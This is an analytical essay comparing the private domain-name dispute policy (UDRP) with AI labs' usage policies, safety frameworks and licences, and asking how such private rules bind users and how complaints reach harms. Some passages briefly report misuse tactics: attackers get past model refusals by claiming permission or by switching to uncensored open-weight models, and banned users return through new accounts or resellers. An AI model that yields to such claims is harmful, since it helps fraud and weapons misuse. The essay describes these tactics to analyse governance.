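# What the history of private internet dispute systems predicts about AI lab self-governance

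## The domain-name dispute policy and the rules AI labs write

The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) is a private procedure that lets trademark owners recover internet addresses that someone else registered in bad faith. A non-profit corporation, not a legislature, adopted it, and it has operated since December 1999. It binds people because everyone who registers an address under .com and most other endings agrees to it by contract. AI labs, the companies that develop advanced AI models, now govern their own field by similar means. They publish rules on what customers may do with a model and on what the labs themselves will do as models become more dangerous.

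The domain-name dispute policy (UDRP) and the AI labs' rules are both private regimes, meaning that a non-state body makes the rules, has a way of applying them, and binds people to them through contract or control of a service. The UDRP has a quarter-century of published decisions. The labs' rules are only a few years old, so evidence of how such rules hold up over time has to come from older examples.

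### Names, squatters and the bodies involved

A domain name, such as anthropic.com, is a readable internet address. Its holder can use it for both a website and email. Names are cheap, each can have only one holder at a time, and the seller does not check whether the buyer has any claim to the words in it. These conditions led to cybersquatting. ICANN's *Revised Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) Status Report* (2022) recounts that in the late 1990s people began registering names that resembled popular trademarks, hoping to sell them at a profit. Some cybersquatters still seek to resell names, but much cybersquatting now involves fraud. WIPO reports a 2025 case in which the holder's use of a name nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account.

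ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, has coordinated the domain-name system since 1998. Registrars sell names to the public, and ICANN's contract with each registrar requires it to carry out the UDRP and include the policy in its agreement with every customer. ICANN also approves the organisations that administer cases, called providers, of which there are currently five. The largest is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency in Geneva, whose recommendations ICANN drew on when it adopted the policy. The Forum, in Minneapolis, is the second largest, and smaller centres operate from Asia, Prague and Canada. For each case, the provider appoints panelists, private individuals who are often intellectual-property lawyers, to read the papers and decide the outcome.

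### One case from complaint to transfer

On 3 December 2025 someone registered hiring-anthropic.com and used it to send fake interview and job offers in the name of Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. The resulting WIPO case, *Anthropic, PBC v. Miles David, Deel*, is about as clear-cut as domain-name disputes get.

As the complainant, Anthropic could choose the dispute provider and had to pay its fees. It filed with WIPO on 16 December. The next day WIPO asked the registrar, Tucows, to confirm who held the name. Under ICANN's *Rules for Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (2013), a registrar has two business days to answer such a request and lock the name, and it may not tell the holder about the case until the name is locked. Otherwise, the holder could transfer the name to someone else, and the complainant would have to pursue the new holder.

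The lock freezes only the ownership record, so the website and email keep working. This is a weakness when the name is used for fraud. Anthropic brought a second case that same month over anthropicsearch.com, which led to an imitation of Anthropic's site. The imitation was still online when the panelist in WIPO's *Anthropic, PBC v. Host Master, Njalla Okta LLC* ruled on 19 January 2026, more than five weeks after the complaint.

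Tucows replied within the day. The public record listed a privacy service instead of the real customer, so Anthropic amended its complaint to add the details Tucows disclosed. The proceedings formally began on 29 December, when WIPO notified the respondent, the holder of the disputed name. A respondent has 20 days to answer, and four more on request. This respondent did not answer, which left Anthropic's evidence unopposed, but the panelist still had to decide whether the complaint proved what it needed to.

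One or three panelists decide each case. The complainant chooses the number when filing, and if the complainant picks one, the respondent can insist on three by paying half of the higher fee. For a three-member panel, each side proposes three candidates. The provider tries to appoint one from each list and chooses the third panelist from five other names after asking both sides for their preferences. Neither side asked for three panelists in this case, and WIPO appointed a single panelist on 22 January. A panel has 14 days to decide. It works from written submissions and holds a hearing, even a remote one, only in exceptional cases.

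The question before it is narrow. Under ICANN's *Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy* (1999) the complainant must prove all of the following:

1. The name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The similarity requirement is easy to meet. The panelist compared the two strings, found that the disputed name contained all of "Anthropic", and gave no weight at this stage to the added word "hiring".

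Legitimate interests are harder to prove, because the complainant has to show that a stranger has none. The policy lists things that count in the holder's favour: having run a genuine business under the name before any notice of the dispute, being commonly known by the name, or making fair or non-commercial use of it. Panels have settled on requiring the complainant to make a plausible initial case, after which the holder has to produce evidence or lose the point.

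The policy gives four examples of bad faith: registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner or a competitor for more than it cost, registering it to keep the owner from using it (as part of a pattern of doing so), registering it to disrupt a competitor, and drawing visitors for gain by creating confusion with the mark. The list is open-ended, and the panelist relied on impersonation and phishing (fraud by deceptive message), which the 1999 text does not mention. Earlier panels had already treated such conduct as bad faith, so the rule had in effect expanded through use, without amendment.

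On 2 February 2026, 48 days after the complaint, the panelist ordered the name transferred to Anthropic. A panel can only transfer or cancel a name. It cannot award damages or costs, and it has no power over the person behind the emails, who may register another name the next day. In the anthropicsearch.com case, the panelist noted that the respondent had recently been involved in at least fifty abusive registrations and called it "a serial cybersquatter", but the order covered only that one name.

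In the last step, the registrar waits ten business days, during which a losing holder can halt the transfer by suing, and then carries out the order. *Repairing Trust in Domain Name Disputes Practices*, a study by Adjibi, Avgetidis and colleagues for a network-security conference in February 2026, reports that this takes 28 business days on average. The provider publishes the full decision, including the reasons and the panelist's name.

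### How much use it gets, and what it costs

Adjibi and colleagues counted 116,341 disputes across the five providers between December 1999 and August 2024. WIPO and the Forum handled 93 percent of them. The policy first covered three domain endings (.com, .net and .org) and now covers more than two thousand.

The number of disputes now appears to have levelled off at a high level. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026) reports a record 6,282 disputes at WIPO that year, barely more than the 6,168 in 2024. Those totals include disputes over country endings such as .au, some of which use local variants of the policy. Combined decisions from WIPO and the Forum fell from 8,244 to 8,236.

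Nearly three quarters of the trademark owners who brought complaints in the decisions that Adjibi and colleagues analysed had filed only once. Fewer than one in three hundred had filed more than a hundred cases each, but they accounted for 23 percent of the total. One-time and frequent filers can both expect to win, as complainants do in more than nine out of ten decided cases.

WIPO charges $1,500 for a case involving up to five domain names before one panelist and $4,000 before three. Adjibi and colleagues estimate that a complainant spends an average of $1,720 without a lawyer and $4,592 with one. For the second figure, they assumed a flat legal fee of $3,000, the median price at six law firms.

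The UDRP is usually compared with a lawsuit under the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act (ACPA), a 1999 American statute that covers much of the same ground. ICANN, citing a law firm's web page, puts the cost of such a suit at $20,000 to $1 million. Adjibi and colleagues, after what they describe as a brief review of federal cases, found that legal fees of around $100,000 were common. Neither figure comes from a careful sample, and the remedies differ, since a court can award up to $100,000 in statutory damages while a UDRP panel can only transfer or cancel a name. Still, even the low end of ICANN's range is more than four times the average cost of a UDRP case with a lawyer. Litigation also takes six months to three years, while Forum cases between 2013 and 2020 took an average of 32 days from commencement to decision.

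The low price mostly benefits complainants. A respondent pays no fee to defend a name before one panelist, but must pay $2,000 for a three-member panel at WIPO.

### What the labs have written

AI labs set out their rules in several kinds of document, which differ in whom they bind and what happens when someone breaks them. News coverage tends to conflate these documents.

A usage policy is a lab's list of what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who reach Claude through another firm's app. It prohibits using Claude for phishing, "including websites or domains that mimic legitimate webpages". The two cases above closely match that description. Anthropic had to prove three things to an outsider to recover the domain name. If the sender of the fake job offers had drafted them with Claude,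 Anthropic would have needed only to suspect a violation to act against the Claude account. It may then "warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access".

Terms of service are the contract that gives a usage policy its legal force. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, describe themselves as "a contract between you and Anthropic" and include the usage policy in that contract. A person agrees to them by accessing the service. The UDRP binds a registrar's customers in the same way, because the registrar's agreement incorporates it by reference, though few customers will ever open it.

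A safety framework, by contrast, constrains the lab that publishes it. In it, the lab sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, opens by describing the policy as a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic undertakes to maintain or improve protections that include automated filters on what the model will discuss, controls on who gets exemptions from the filters, and security measures.

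The same document lists more ambitious measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." A customer who breaks the usage policy can lose an account, but the framework gives customers and rivals no comparable power over Anthropic if the company falls short of it.

An open-weight licence sets out what people may do with a model that a lab gives away. The lab publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and anyone can then download a copy and run it on their own machines. Some licences impose almost no conditions, while others include a usage policy, as Meta's licence for its Llama 3.1 models did in 2024. Under that licence, Meta could end the permission of a user who broke the terms, and the user then had to delete the model. But Meta cannot switch off a copy on the user's computer,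 so to enforce the clause against someone who ignores it, Meta would have to find the user and go to court.

### Where the two regimes match

Of the rules AI labs write, the usage policy for a hosted model is most like the UDRP. Both apply to people through a standard contract they accept to get a service. Both can usually be enforced without a court order, because the service provider can transfer the domain name or close the account.

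The UDRP and AI labs' usage policies divide labour very differently. ICANN adopts the domain-name rules, a trademark owner files a complaint, a provider runs the case, a panelist decides it and a registrar carries out the result. Anthropic writes its own usage policy, monitors for violations, judges them and imposes the penalty. An open-weight licence is still a contract, but the lab no longer controls access to the model once users have downloaded it. Safety frameworks are the hardest to compare with the UDRP because they are a lab's promises to restrain itself, and the UDRP contains nothing much like that from ICANN.

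How well the UDRP's record predicts the future of AI lab self-governance depends on why the policy has worked as it has. If its reach and staying power came from contracts and control of a service, the record should apply fairly well to labs with hosted models, which have both. If they came from the separation of roles, or from limiting disputes to a three-part question about a name, the record will apply badly, especially to the safety frameworks, which matter most.

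## Control over access: what makes a private rule bind

The UDRP binds people who never asked for it and who could safely ignore a trademark owner's letter. Helfer and Dinwoodie (2001), in *Designing Non-National Systems*, traced that power to ICANN's monopoly over a resource everyone needs. A computer finds a website by looking up its name, starting from a single master list, the root, which points to the directory for each ending, such as .com or .org. A company left out of the root can still sell names, but almost nobody's computer will find them. ICANN can therefore set conditions for getting in, including the dispute policy. The same control makes decisions easy to enforce, because transferring a name only requires changing a database entry.

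ICANN held this position through agreements with the US Department of Commerce, so its private monopoly had government backing. In 2000, Froomkin argued in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that the arrangement was illegal. Helfer and Dinwoodie left open whether the model could work without a monopoly, but advised against copying it uncritically even if it could, partly because the model addressed cybersquatting, which everyone condemned.

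### The chain from the root to the customer

ICANN has no contract with the person who registered hiring-anthropic.com, so it enforces its rules on that person through other companies, starting with the registry, which runs the database for one domain ending. In July 2026 ICANN signed VeriSign as the registry for a new ending, .web. ICANN's *Registry Agreement* (2026) requires VeriSign to follow ICANN's policies, including future ones within set limits. VeriSign may take registrations from the public only through registrars that ICANN has accredited, and those registrars have signed with ICANN too.

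ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023) requires registrars to carry out the UDRP and to make every customer agree that a name may be suspended, cancelled or transferred to resolve a dispute. Some registrars sell through resellers, and Com Laude's *ICANN obligations relating to the provision of registrar services by third parties*, an extract from the 2013 version of the contract, shows that resellers must pass on the same terms.

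The customer's agreement is at the bottom, and in it the registrar promises that "we will cancel, transfer or otherwise make changes" when a panel's decision requires it. The holder may not move the name to another person or registrar during a case or for 15 business days afterwards. Under ICANN's text, the only remedy for a holder who objects to a change in the policy is to give up the name without a refund.

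Registrars compete for customers, and a holder can move a domain name from one to another unless it is in dispute. Moving it does not avoid the UDRP, because every accredited registrar has signed the same contract. But the policy applies to country-code domains only if the local manager adopts it.

A trademark owner who wins a UDRP case does not need a court to enforce the decision. Someone who wins a lawsuit against a stranger abroad may have to find the stranger and persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Post points out in *Internet Infrastructure and IP Censorship* that a UDRP decision can take effect wherever the parties are, because the domain databases work globally. But the decision is final only if nobody takes it to court, since a lawsuit filed during the ten-business-day wait halts the transfer.

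### How well registrars carry out decisions

ICANN can withdraw the accreditation of a registrar that breaks its contract, and it uses this power. In 2025 it sent 13 registrars a total of ten breach notices and eight termination notices. CADE's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (2026) reports that the Estonian company behind Trustname.com lost its accreditation in September 2026 after failing to deal properly with reports of phishing, and that ICANN arranged to move its customers' domain names to other registrars. The company had received four breach notices in 78 days, according to CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate*.

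Very few of the complaints ICANN receives concern the UDRP. In December 2025 it received four about registrars' handling of UDRP cases and 1,438 about abuse. The low number may mean that registrars are complying, but trademark owners also have little basis for complaining about a slow transfer, because the policy sets no deadline after the ten-day wait.

Many transfers are slow. Adjibi and colleagues found a median of 24 business days, along with the average of 28 cited earlier. They had to infer the dates because the four providers that answered their request said they do not track when registrars act. For each name that a panel had ordered transferred, the researchers searched daily copies of the domain databases from October 2020 to December 2024 for the first day after the decision on which the name pointed to different servers. They dropped outliers before calculating both figures, which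 probably understates the longest delays.

Delay does the most harm when the name is part of a fraud. At least one security scanner had flagged 5,678 of the names as malicious before the panel's decision. Registrars transferred 2,966 of these within the median time and took up to 80 business days, or about four months, to transfer the rest. The study puts the remainder at 2,751 in its abstract and 2,791 in its introduction, but subtraction gives 2,712. All three figures count a name transferred on day 25 the same as one transferred on day 80. A flag from one scanner is also weak evidence that a name is malicious, although on average five scanners had flagged these names.

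A lab that hosts its own model does not depend on a registrar and can act within seconds.

### One violation in four settings

Usage policies commonly forbid using a model to write fake job offers in another company's name. What a lab can do about a violation depends on how the user gets access to the model.

If a user has an account with the lab, every request passes through computers that the lab runs or rents. The lab can scan for fraud, train the model to refuse, and close the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations, including scams, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ban on a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that wrote posts for a Russian network. Both companies chose which cases to publish, so the reports cannot show how much misuse the companies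 missed.

Closing an account also achieves less than taking away a domain name. A squatter who loses a domain name can't replace it, because each name is unique, but a banned user can reach the same model just as well through a second account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-language operator who ran several accounts while developing malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell Claude to rival labs, which train their own models on its answers. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, and these services replace each account that Anthropic bans.

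A lab may be able to shut off a model for everyone but not for a particular group of users. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused access for everyone. Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026) says it did so because checking every user's nationality is virtually impossible.

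The writer might instead reach the same model through a cloud company or reseller. This intermediary then deals with the customer, and its contract with the lab determines what the lab can see. Klyman (2024) compares 30 developers' policies in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* and notes that such contracts often restrict use, but that it is unclear how far they alter the lab's own rules. ICANN does not leave its resellers free to alter its rules. A lab that learns of the fake job offers can press the intermediary to cut off the customer or, more drastically, can stop supplying the intermediary.

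A lab's ban may not stop a person from using its models through an intermediary either. The blogger chasepd, in *How an erroneous ban led me to discover a thriving ecosystem*, describes losing access to Claude through Anthropic and finding the same models on OpenRouter, which sells access to many labs' models. This is one person's account of a ban that may have been a mistake, but getting around it took no technical skill.

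If the writer downloads the model's weights, the lab cannot see how the writer uses them. Like Meta with Llama, it can at most try to find the writer and sue over the licence. Anyone who holds the weights can also retrain the model, so its training to refuse is not a secure barrier. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of how attackers use AI by the security company Cisco Talos, describes an attacker who abandoned a restricted model for an uncensored version, which completed the task. Open weights were already common in April 2024, when 12 of the 30 developers in Klyman's comparison had released the weights of their main models.

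The hardest setting to classify is a private deployment, where a customer runs the model inside a network that the lab cannot see into. The German developer Aleph Alpha, for example, has supplied weights to customers on their own premises. The lab at least knows who its customer is and can require audits or reports in the contract. But it will probably learn about the fake job offers only if the customer or a victim reports them. It can then withhold updates or refuse to renew. A court might not enforce the contract, and a customer as powerful as the US military may not accept the terms at all, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

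Until then, the lab relies on the model to refuse. Cisco Talos found this a low barrier in the cases it studied. Attackers mostly just told the model they had permission, and it complied. A private customer has no need to change suppliers while the model keeps working, and can look for another when the contract ends.

### Many labs, and no ICANN above them

In every setting the writer can also switch to another lab's model. Labs compete much as registrars do, but no body above them makes them all apply the same terms. Klyman counted 127 distinct prohibited uses across the 30 policies. Anthropic's policy listed 69, and the policy of Writer, a smaller developer, listed 14. Disinformation appeared in 26 policies and weapons in only seven. These counts probably exaggerate the gaps, since a general ban on illegal or harmful conduct may cover uses that a policy does not name. Enforcement may well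 differ more than the wording does, but labs rarely disclose how they enforce their policies, so it is hard to tell.

*Private Internet Governance* (Kesan, 2003) compares ICANN's dispute system with online privacy programmes such as BBBOnline, which handled consumers' complaints only against firms that had registered with it. Kesan wanted government to set minimum standards, bring more firms into such schemes and act as enforcer of last resort. Kesan also wanted outside oversight to prevent the capture of private regulators. A monopoly like ICANN's prevents firms from opting out but does not make the regulator trustworthy.

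### What could take the place of a monopoly

Labs can warn one another about users they ban. When Anthropic disrupts an operation, it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". If it catches the person writing fake job offers, a warning might help the next lab spot the same pattern sooner. The other lab would still decide whether to act, and the warning would not affect a copy of a model running on the writer's own computer. Banned users easily return to the same lab under new accounts, so sharing intelligence is likely to slow them down but not keep them out.

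Labs could also agree on a common list of forbidden uses and promise to enforce it. That would come closer to what ICANN's contracts do, but the commitments Klyman examined were much weaker. American companies had voluntarily committed to report appropriate and inappropriate uses of their models, but they had no duty to enforce their usage policies or ban any particular use. Chinese guidance from February 2024 required developers to prohibit 31 risks, but that requirement came from the state. Labs also have a reason to stay out of a voluntary agreement, since they can take the customers whom participating labs turn away. Anthropic's unwillingness to adopt on its own the safety measures it proposed for the whole industry fits this pattern.

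The case for lab control is stronger at the frontier, where only a few companies can build the most capable models. If a harmful task needs one of those models, a handful of labs applying the same rule would come close to a monopoly over access. How long that lasts depends on open-weight models. As of late 2026, the best of these are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months, but many customers do not need the most capable model. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that businesses had open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu as substitutes within a week of the June suspension. Those models were good enough to serve as a second source, though not necessarily as good as Fable 5.

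Access to a frontier model hardly matters for fake job offers, since much weaker models can write a convincing email. Even the cases Anthropic published in September 2026 as the most notable and novel involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one, a distillation case, involved the Fable or Mythos class. This may be partly because those models were new and few customers had Mythos, so it doesn't prove that attackers had no use for them.

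Control over access should matter more for tasks that weaker models cannot yet do. Malwarebytes reports that US officials feared someone could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to find software vulnerabilities. If the leading labs all blocked this use, the block might hold until open-weight models caught up. A few months could be enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws, but it would not be lasting governance.

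Chips and cloud computing are the nearest thing AI has to the root of the domain name system. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialised chips, and few companies can supply them. Those suppliers could in principle require labs to follow safety rules, much as ICANN makes registries follow its policies. This would work better on labs than on their users, because a large training run is hard to hide, while someone with a downloaded model may need only one machine. Chip makers also normally cannot take a chip back after selling it, which makes chips more like downloaded weights than domain names.

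When a control point is built for one purpose, people also try to use it for others. Post calls the UDRP a "proof of concept" for enforcing legal rights across the internet through the domain-name system, and links it to SOPA and PIPA, two failed American bills that would have used that system against copyright piracy. Anyone with similar power over computing would probably face pressure to use it for more than AI safety.

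Unlike chipmakers, cloud companies can cut off a customer at any time. But they do not necessarily see what a customer's model is writing. They also compete with one another, so a customer that one company turns away can try another unless they all apply the same rule.

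## Which harms a complaint-driven system can reach

Control over access matters only once someone notices a violation and decides to act on it. Under the UDRP, a trademark owner has to do both, because ICANN does not look for cybersquatters and panelists cannot open cases themselves.

The difference in harms is the most serious reason to doubt that the UDRP's history predicts much about AI labs. The UDRP deals with harm that has already begun, to a victim who is easy to identify and can pay to complain. Nearly everyone condemns the conduct, and transferring the domain name remedies the harm. An AI catastrophe might be sudden and irreversible and might hurt everyone at once, and the lab that wrote the rule might be the one that broke it.

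### How well the objection describes the UDRP

The objection is right about timing. The UDRP's designers intended it to work after the fact. WIPO's *The Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1999), the report that led to the policy, reports little or no support for checking each application against existing trademarks, because people wanted registration to stay cheap and fast. Some also asked for a way to suspend a name at short notice, but WIPO thought the ordinary procedure would be quick enough. A faster track was still only a proposal in WIPO's *Executive Summary Table of Recommendations* (2025).

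A trademark owner can sometimes act before a domain name has deceived anyone, though never before it has been registered. Under ICANN's policy, a pattern of blocking owners from domain names that match their trademarks is evidence of bad-faith use as well as bad-faith registration.

Filing a complaint also costs money. WIPO wanted panels to be able to make the loser pay, because squatters risk little if they never have to pay. ICANN instead made the complainant pay in most cases. A WIPO review (2025) reports that filing fees total millions of dollars a year and recommends considering a subsidy, especially for small firms and non-profits. One cent from each registration or renewal would raise about $2 million a year.

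A subsidy cannot help if there is no complainant. WIPO ran into this problem with the generic names of drugs, which have no trademark owner to defend them because the health sector deliberately keeps them free of private ownership. In a second inquiry, WIPO proposed that any interested party could report a domain name identical to a generic drug name. WIPO would check the match with the World Health Organization, and the registrar would then cancel the registration. WIPO could propose opening complaints to anyone because checking one only required comparing two names, whereas few violations of an AI lab's rules are that easy to verify.

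### Why agreement about the wrong mattered

WIPO's first draft would have sent every intellectual-property dispute over a domain name to the new procedure. Most commenters thought this was too broad. They feared that honest domain holders would have to pay to defend themselves and that trademark owners would use complaints to harass them. They also pointed out that trademark law differs between countries. WIPO narrowed the procedure to deliberate, bad-faith trademark violations. It noted that participants at all 17 consultation meetings had agreed that cybersquatting was wrong.

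People who attend WIPO consultations are not a representative sample of world opinion, but their agreement does seem to have made it easier to impose a single private rule on people everywhere. It also spared the UDRP most conflicts between national values. Helfer and Dinwoodie expected those values to be harder to reconcile in other fields.

WIPO's second inquiry bears them out. It found that there were no international rules on the use of personal names and that national rules differed widely, so it left governments to decide whether they wanted any international rules. It recommended doing nothing about the names businesses trade under. The UDRP's text still covers only trademarks, and the 2025 review left any expansion to the ICANN council responsible for such policy.

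Panelists have been less restrained. A law-faculty blog post from the University of Oxford (2020) describes how they transferred juliaroberts.com and hillaryclinton.com by treating unregistered personal names as common-law trademarks. Famous people can therefore use the UDRP in a way that unknown people cannot. Agreement about the core of a rule helped the regime get started, but panelists still went beyond that core.

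### What a transfer repairs, and whom a panel can judge

The objection overstates what a domain name transfer remedies. WIPO left out damages to keep the procedure simple, so someone who sent money to a fake recruiter gets nothing back when the domain name is transferred. The transfer only stops the same name from being used on the next person. Many remedies for AI misuse can meet that lower standard.

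UDRP decisions, however, provide no evidence about rule-breaking by the regime itself. The policy covers disputes between a domain holder and "any party other than us", where "us" is the registrar, and it forbids holders to name the registrar as a party. ICANN can discipline registrars separately, but a UDRP panel does not decide whether a registrar or ICANN has kept its promises.

How much this matters for AI depends on the harm. Four cases, from an injured individual to a lab that breaks its own promise, show where complaints stop being useful.

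### A deepfake of a named person

Suppose someone uses an image model to make a sexual picture of a real woman and posts it online. She is an identifiable victim and can complain as soon as she finds out. In the United States, she would complain to the platform first. The FTC's guide *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that if the platform has not removed the image after 48 hours, she can report the platform to the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, under the Take It Down Act.

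Removal helps, but less than a domain transfer does, because only one person can hold a domain name, whereas anyone who saved the picture can post it again. If she knew whose model had made the picture, she could also complain to the lab, which could close the user's account and might even sue. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

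Complaining can be dangerous. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a group of women sued xAI over sexual deepfakes of them. The judge let them keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. UDRP decisions normally name both sides, so a lab that copied the procedure for deepfakes would have to withhold complainants' names.

People also agree less about borderline cases. Few people defend sexual images of someone who never consented, but a satirical video of a politician can use the same technology. A few members of a US Senate committee raised free-speech concerns before the committee approved a bill for a broader deepfake reporting system, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

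Some complainants blame the company as well as the user. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) reports that the company denies liability in a British lawmaker's case over fake images of her made with Grok. Complaining to the lab is little use in such a dispute, because the lab would be judging itself. Minnesota has tried to prevent such images by banning apps and websites that let users generate them, with fines of $500,000. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports that xAI's challenge did not stop the law.

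### Fraud run with a chatbot

The fake job offers sent in Anthropic's name victimized both the company and the job seekers, who stood to lose money, but only Anthropic could use the UDRP because it owned the trademark. Adjibi and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a cybersecurity firm used the policy to stop someone from emailing job offers in its name. A company that defends its brand also protects strangers, but it has no such reason to act against an invented investment fund or a romance scam that uses nobody's name.

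Of the 165,681 domain names that trademark owners contested successfully, at least one security scanner had flagged 12,253 (about 7 percent) as malicious before the complaint. The true share is probably higher, because scanners are bad at spotting carefully targeted deception. Still, the UDRP's high win rate mostly reflects its handling of cybersquatting other than fraud.

If the fraudster wrote the emails with a chatbot, a victim would also have trouble finding out which lab to contact. Anyone can look up the registrar of a domain name that appears in an email, but the text usually carries no sign of which model produced it. The lab may have the text without knowing that the job is fake.

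Reporting fraud can still be worthwhile, because fraudsters tend to repeat their schemes. If an impersonated company works out which lab's model the fraudster used and reports it, the lab could close the account in the second week. That may protect people the fraudster would have contacted in the third, though it will not recover money already lost.

### Help with a biological weapon

Almost everyone condemns the use of disease as a weapon, so this case meets the condition that Helfer and Dinwoodie thought important. A complaint system still fails, because the person asking for help will not report the request and the people at risk do not know the conversation took place. An acquaintance might learn of the plan and alert the lab or the police, but a safety system cannot depend on that.

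Complaints would also come too late. Once the model has given a useful answer, closing the account does not take the knowledge back. After an attack, many people would complain, but nothing a lab could do for them would be adequate. The effective remedy is to refuse or block the answer before the user sees it.

People who agree that an attack would be wrong may still disagree about which answers a model should withhold. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) lists whether models significantly raise the risk of biological and chemical weapons as a question still in dispute. The same explanation of how a virus spreads could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Even in a hard cybersquatting case, a panel can publish its reasons without teaching anyone to do damage, but a detailed public ruling on why a model's answer was dangerous might teach someone how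 to cause harm.

Blocking answers gives legitimate biologists grounds to complain when the model refuses their questions or the lab closes their accounts. They know what happened and can benefit from a reversal. Complaints are therefore better suited to correcting excessive caution than to catching dangerous help. A lab that learned mainly from complaints would hear far more about answers it wrongly withheld than about answers it wrongly gave, and would be under pressure to loosen its filters.

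### A lab that passes its own safety threshold

A safety framework typically sets a threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the lab promises stronger protections. Suppose a lab finds that a model in training has crossed its threshold and continues without those protections. The timing is better than in the weapons case because the lab breaks its promise before any catastrophe, perhaps months before. A complaint could in principle arrive while stopping the training, securing the model or delaying its release would still help.

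Complainants who both know about a harm and can speak about it are hard to find. Hadfield argues that governments, the public and most academic scientists largely know only what AI companies choose to disclose, while those who might know more work inside the companies and are bound to secrecy. Letting any interested party complain, as WIPO proposed for drug names, would achieve little if outsiders had no facts to put in the complaint. An employee might have the facts, but under a purely private framework the complaint would go to the employer, which would also decide on the remedy.

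People also agree less about what counts as a wrong. Breaking a public promise looks bad to most people, but whether they think the threshold was in the right place depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. Hadfield notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think AI poses existential risks, while Yann LeCun thinks such fears are ridiculous. The three shared computing's Turing Award for the research behind modern AI.

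Hadfield proposes replacing the missing complainant with a government registry. Developers would have to confidentially disclose their most advanced models' size, training data, safety tests and known risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so suspending its registration would work as an "off-switch". Suspension could stop sales quickly, but it would do less about a model that a lab was still training or using only internally, where a breach of the threshold might first matter.

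Governments can also complain about a lab's public promises. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) describes suits in which Virginia and Oregon allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful. The courts have not ruled on the allegations. A similar suit over a safety framework would not need an injured individual, but it would need evidence. Grok's images circulated in public, but if a lab skips a precaution during training, there may be no evidence of it outside the lab.

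### What labs do before anyone complains

Labs can reply that their testing, refusals and monitoring, including Anthropic's filters for weapons questions, do not depend on a victim coming forward. Resolving disputes is only one part of how labs govern their models, and a minor part for the worst harms.

Labs' ability to screen for harm in advance is a good defence of the labs, but it doesn't support comparing them with the UDRP. Registrars sell names without screening them, so the UDRP's 25 years offer almost no evidence on whether a private body screens well, or keeps doing so when it loses customers as a result. Prevention also doesn't solve the problem of a lab breaking its own rules, since the lab usually runs the tests and the monitoring. Outside evaluators could reduce that problem, but the UDRP has no equivalent.

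The domain-name record therefore applies most directly to usage-policy rules against impersonation, fraud and sexual deepfakes, where a lab hosts the model and someone outside the lab can report the harm. It should also be a fair guide to disputes brought by users who think a lab has wrongly refused their requests or banned them. For rules against weapons assistance, it can help predict how a lab will treat users who bring such disputes, but not how many dangerous requests will get through.

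The inference from UDRP cases is weakest for safety frameworks, because the cases cannot show whether a lab will stop at its own threshold. The more useful history is how ICANN made the policy, who could change it, and whom the people deciding cases depended on. The same questions about power arise when a lab writes and applies its own framework, even if no one files a complaint.

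## Legitimacy: who has a say in the rules

A private body that controls something people need can make them obey its rules, even rules they have no reason to accept. But people who think a rule is illegitimate are more likely to evade it, sue over it or ask a legislature to replace it.

People have four main grounds for accepting a rule. They may have consented to it. They, or someone who speaks for them, may have taken part in writing it. Whoever applies it may follow a fair procedure, which means giving notice, hearing both sides and deciding impartially. Or the rule may produce good results. A rule can be strong on one ground and weak on another. Few drivers agreed to their town's parking rules, but drivers can vote for the council that made them and contest a ticket.

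### What clicking "I agree" settles

Clicking "I agree" is usually enough to form a contract with a registrar or a lab, but it does little to make the terms legitimate, because most people do not read them and those who do cannot negotiate them. The contract also covers only the people who enter it. A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake may never have agreed to anything with the lab whose model produced it.

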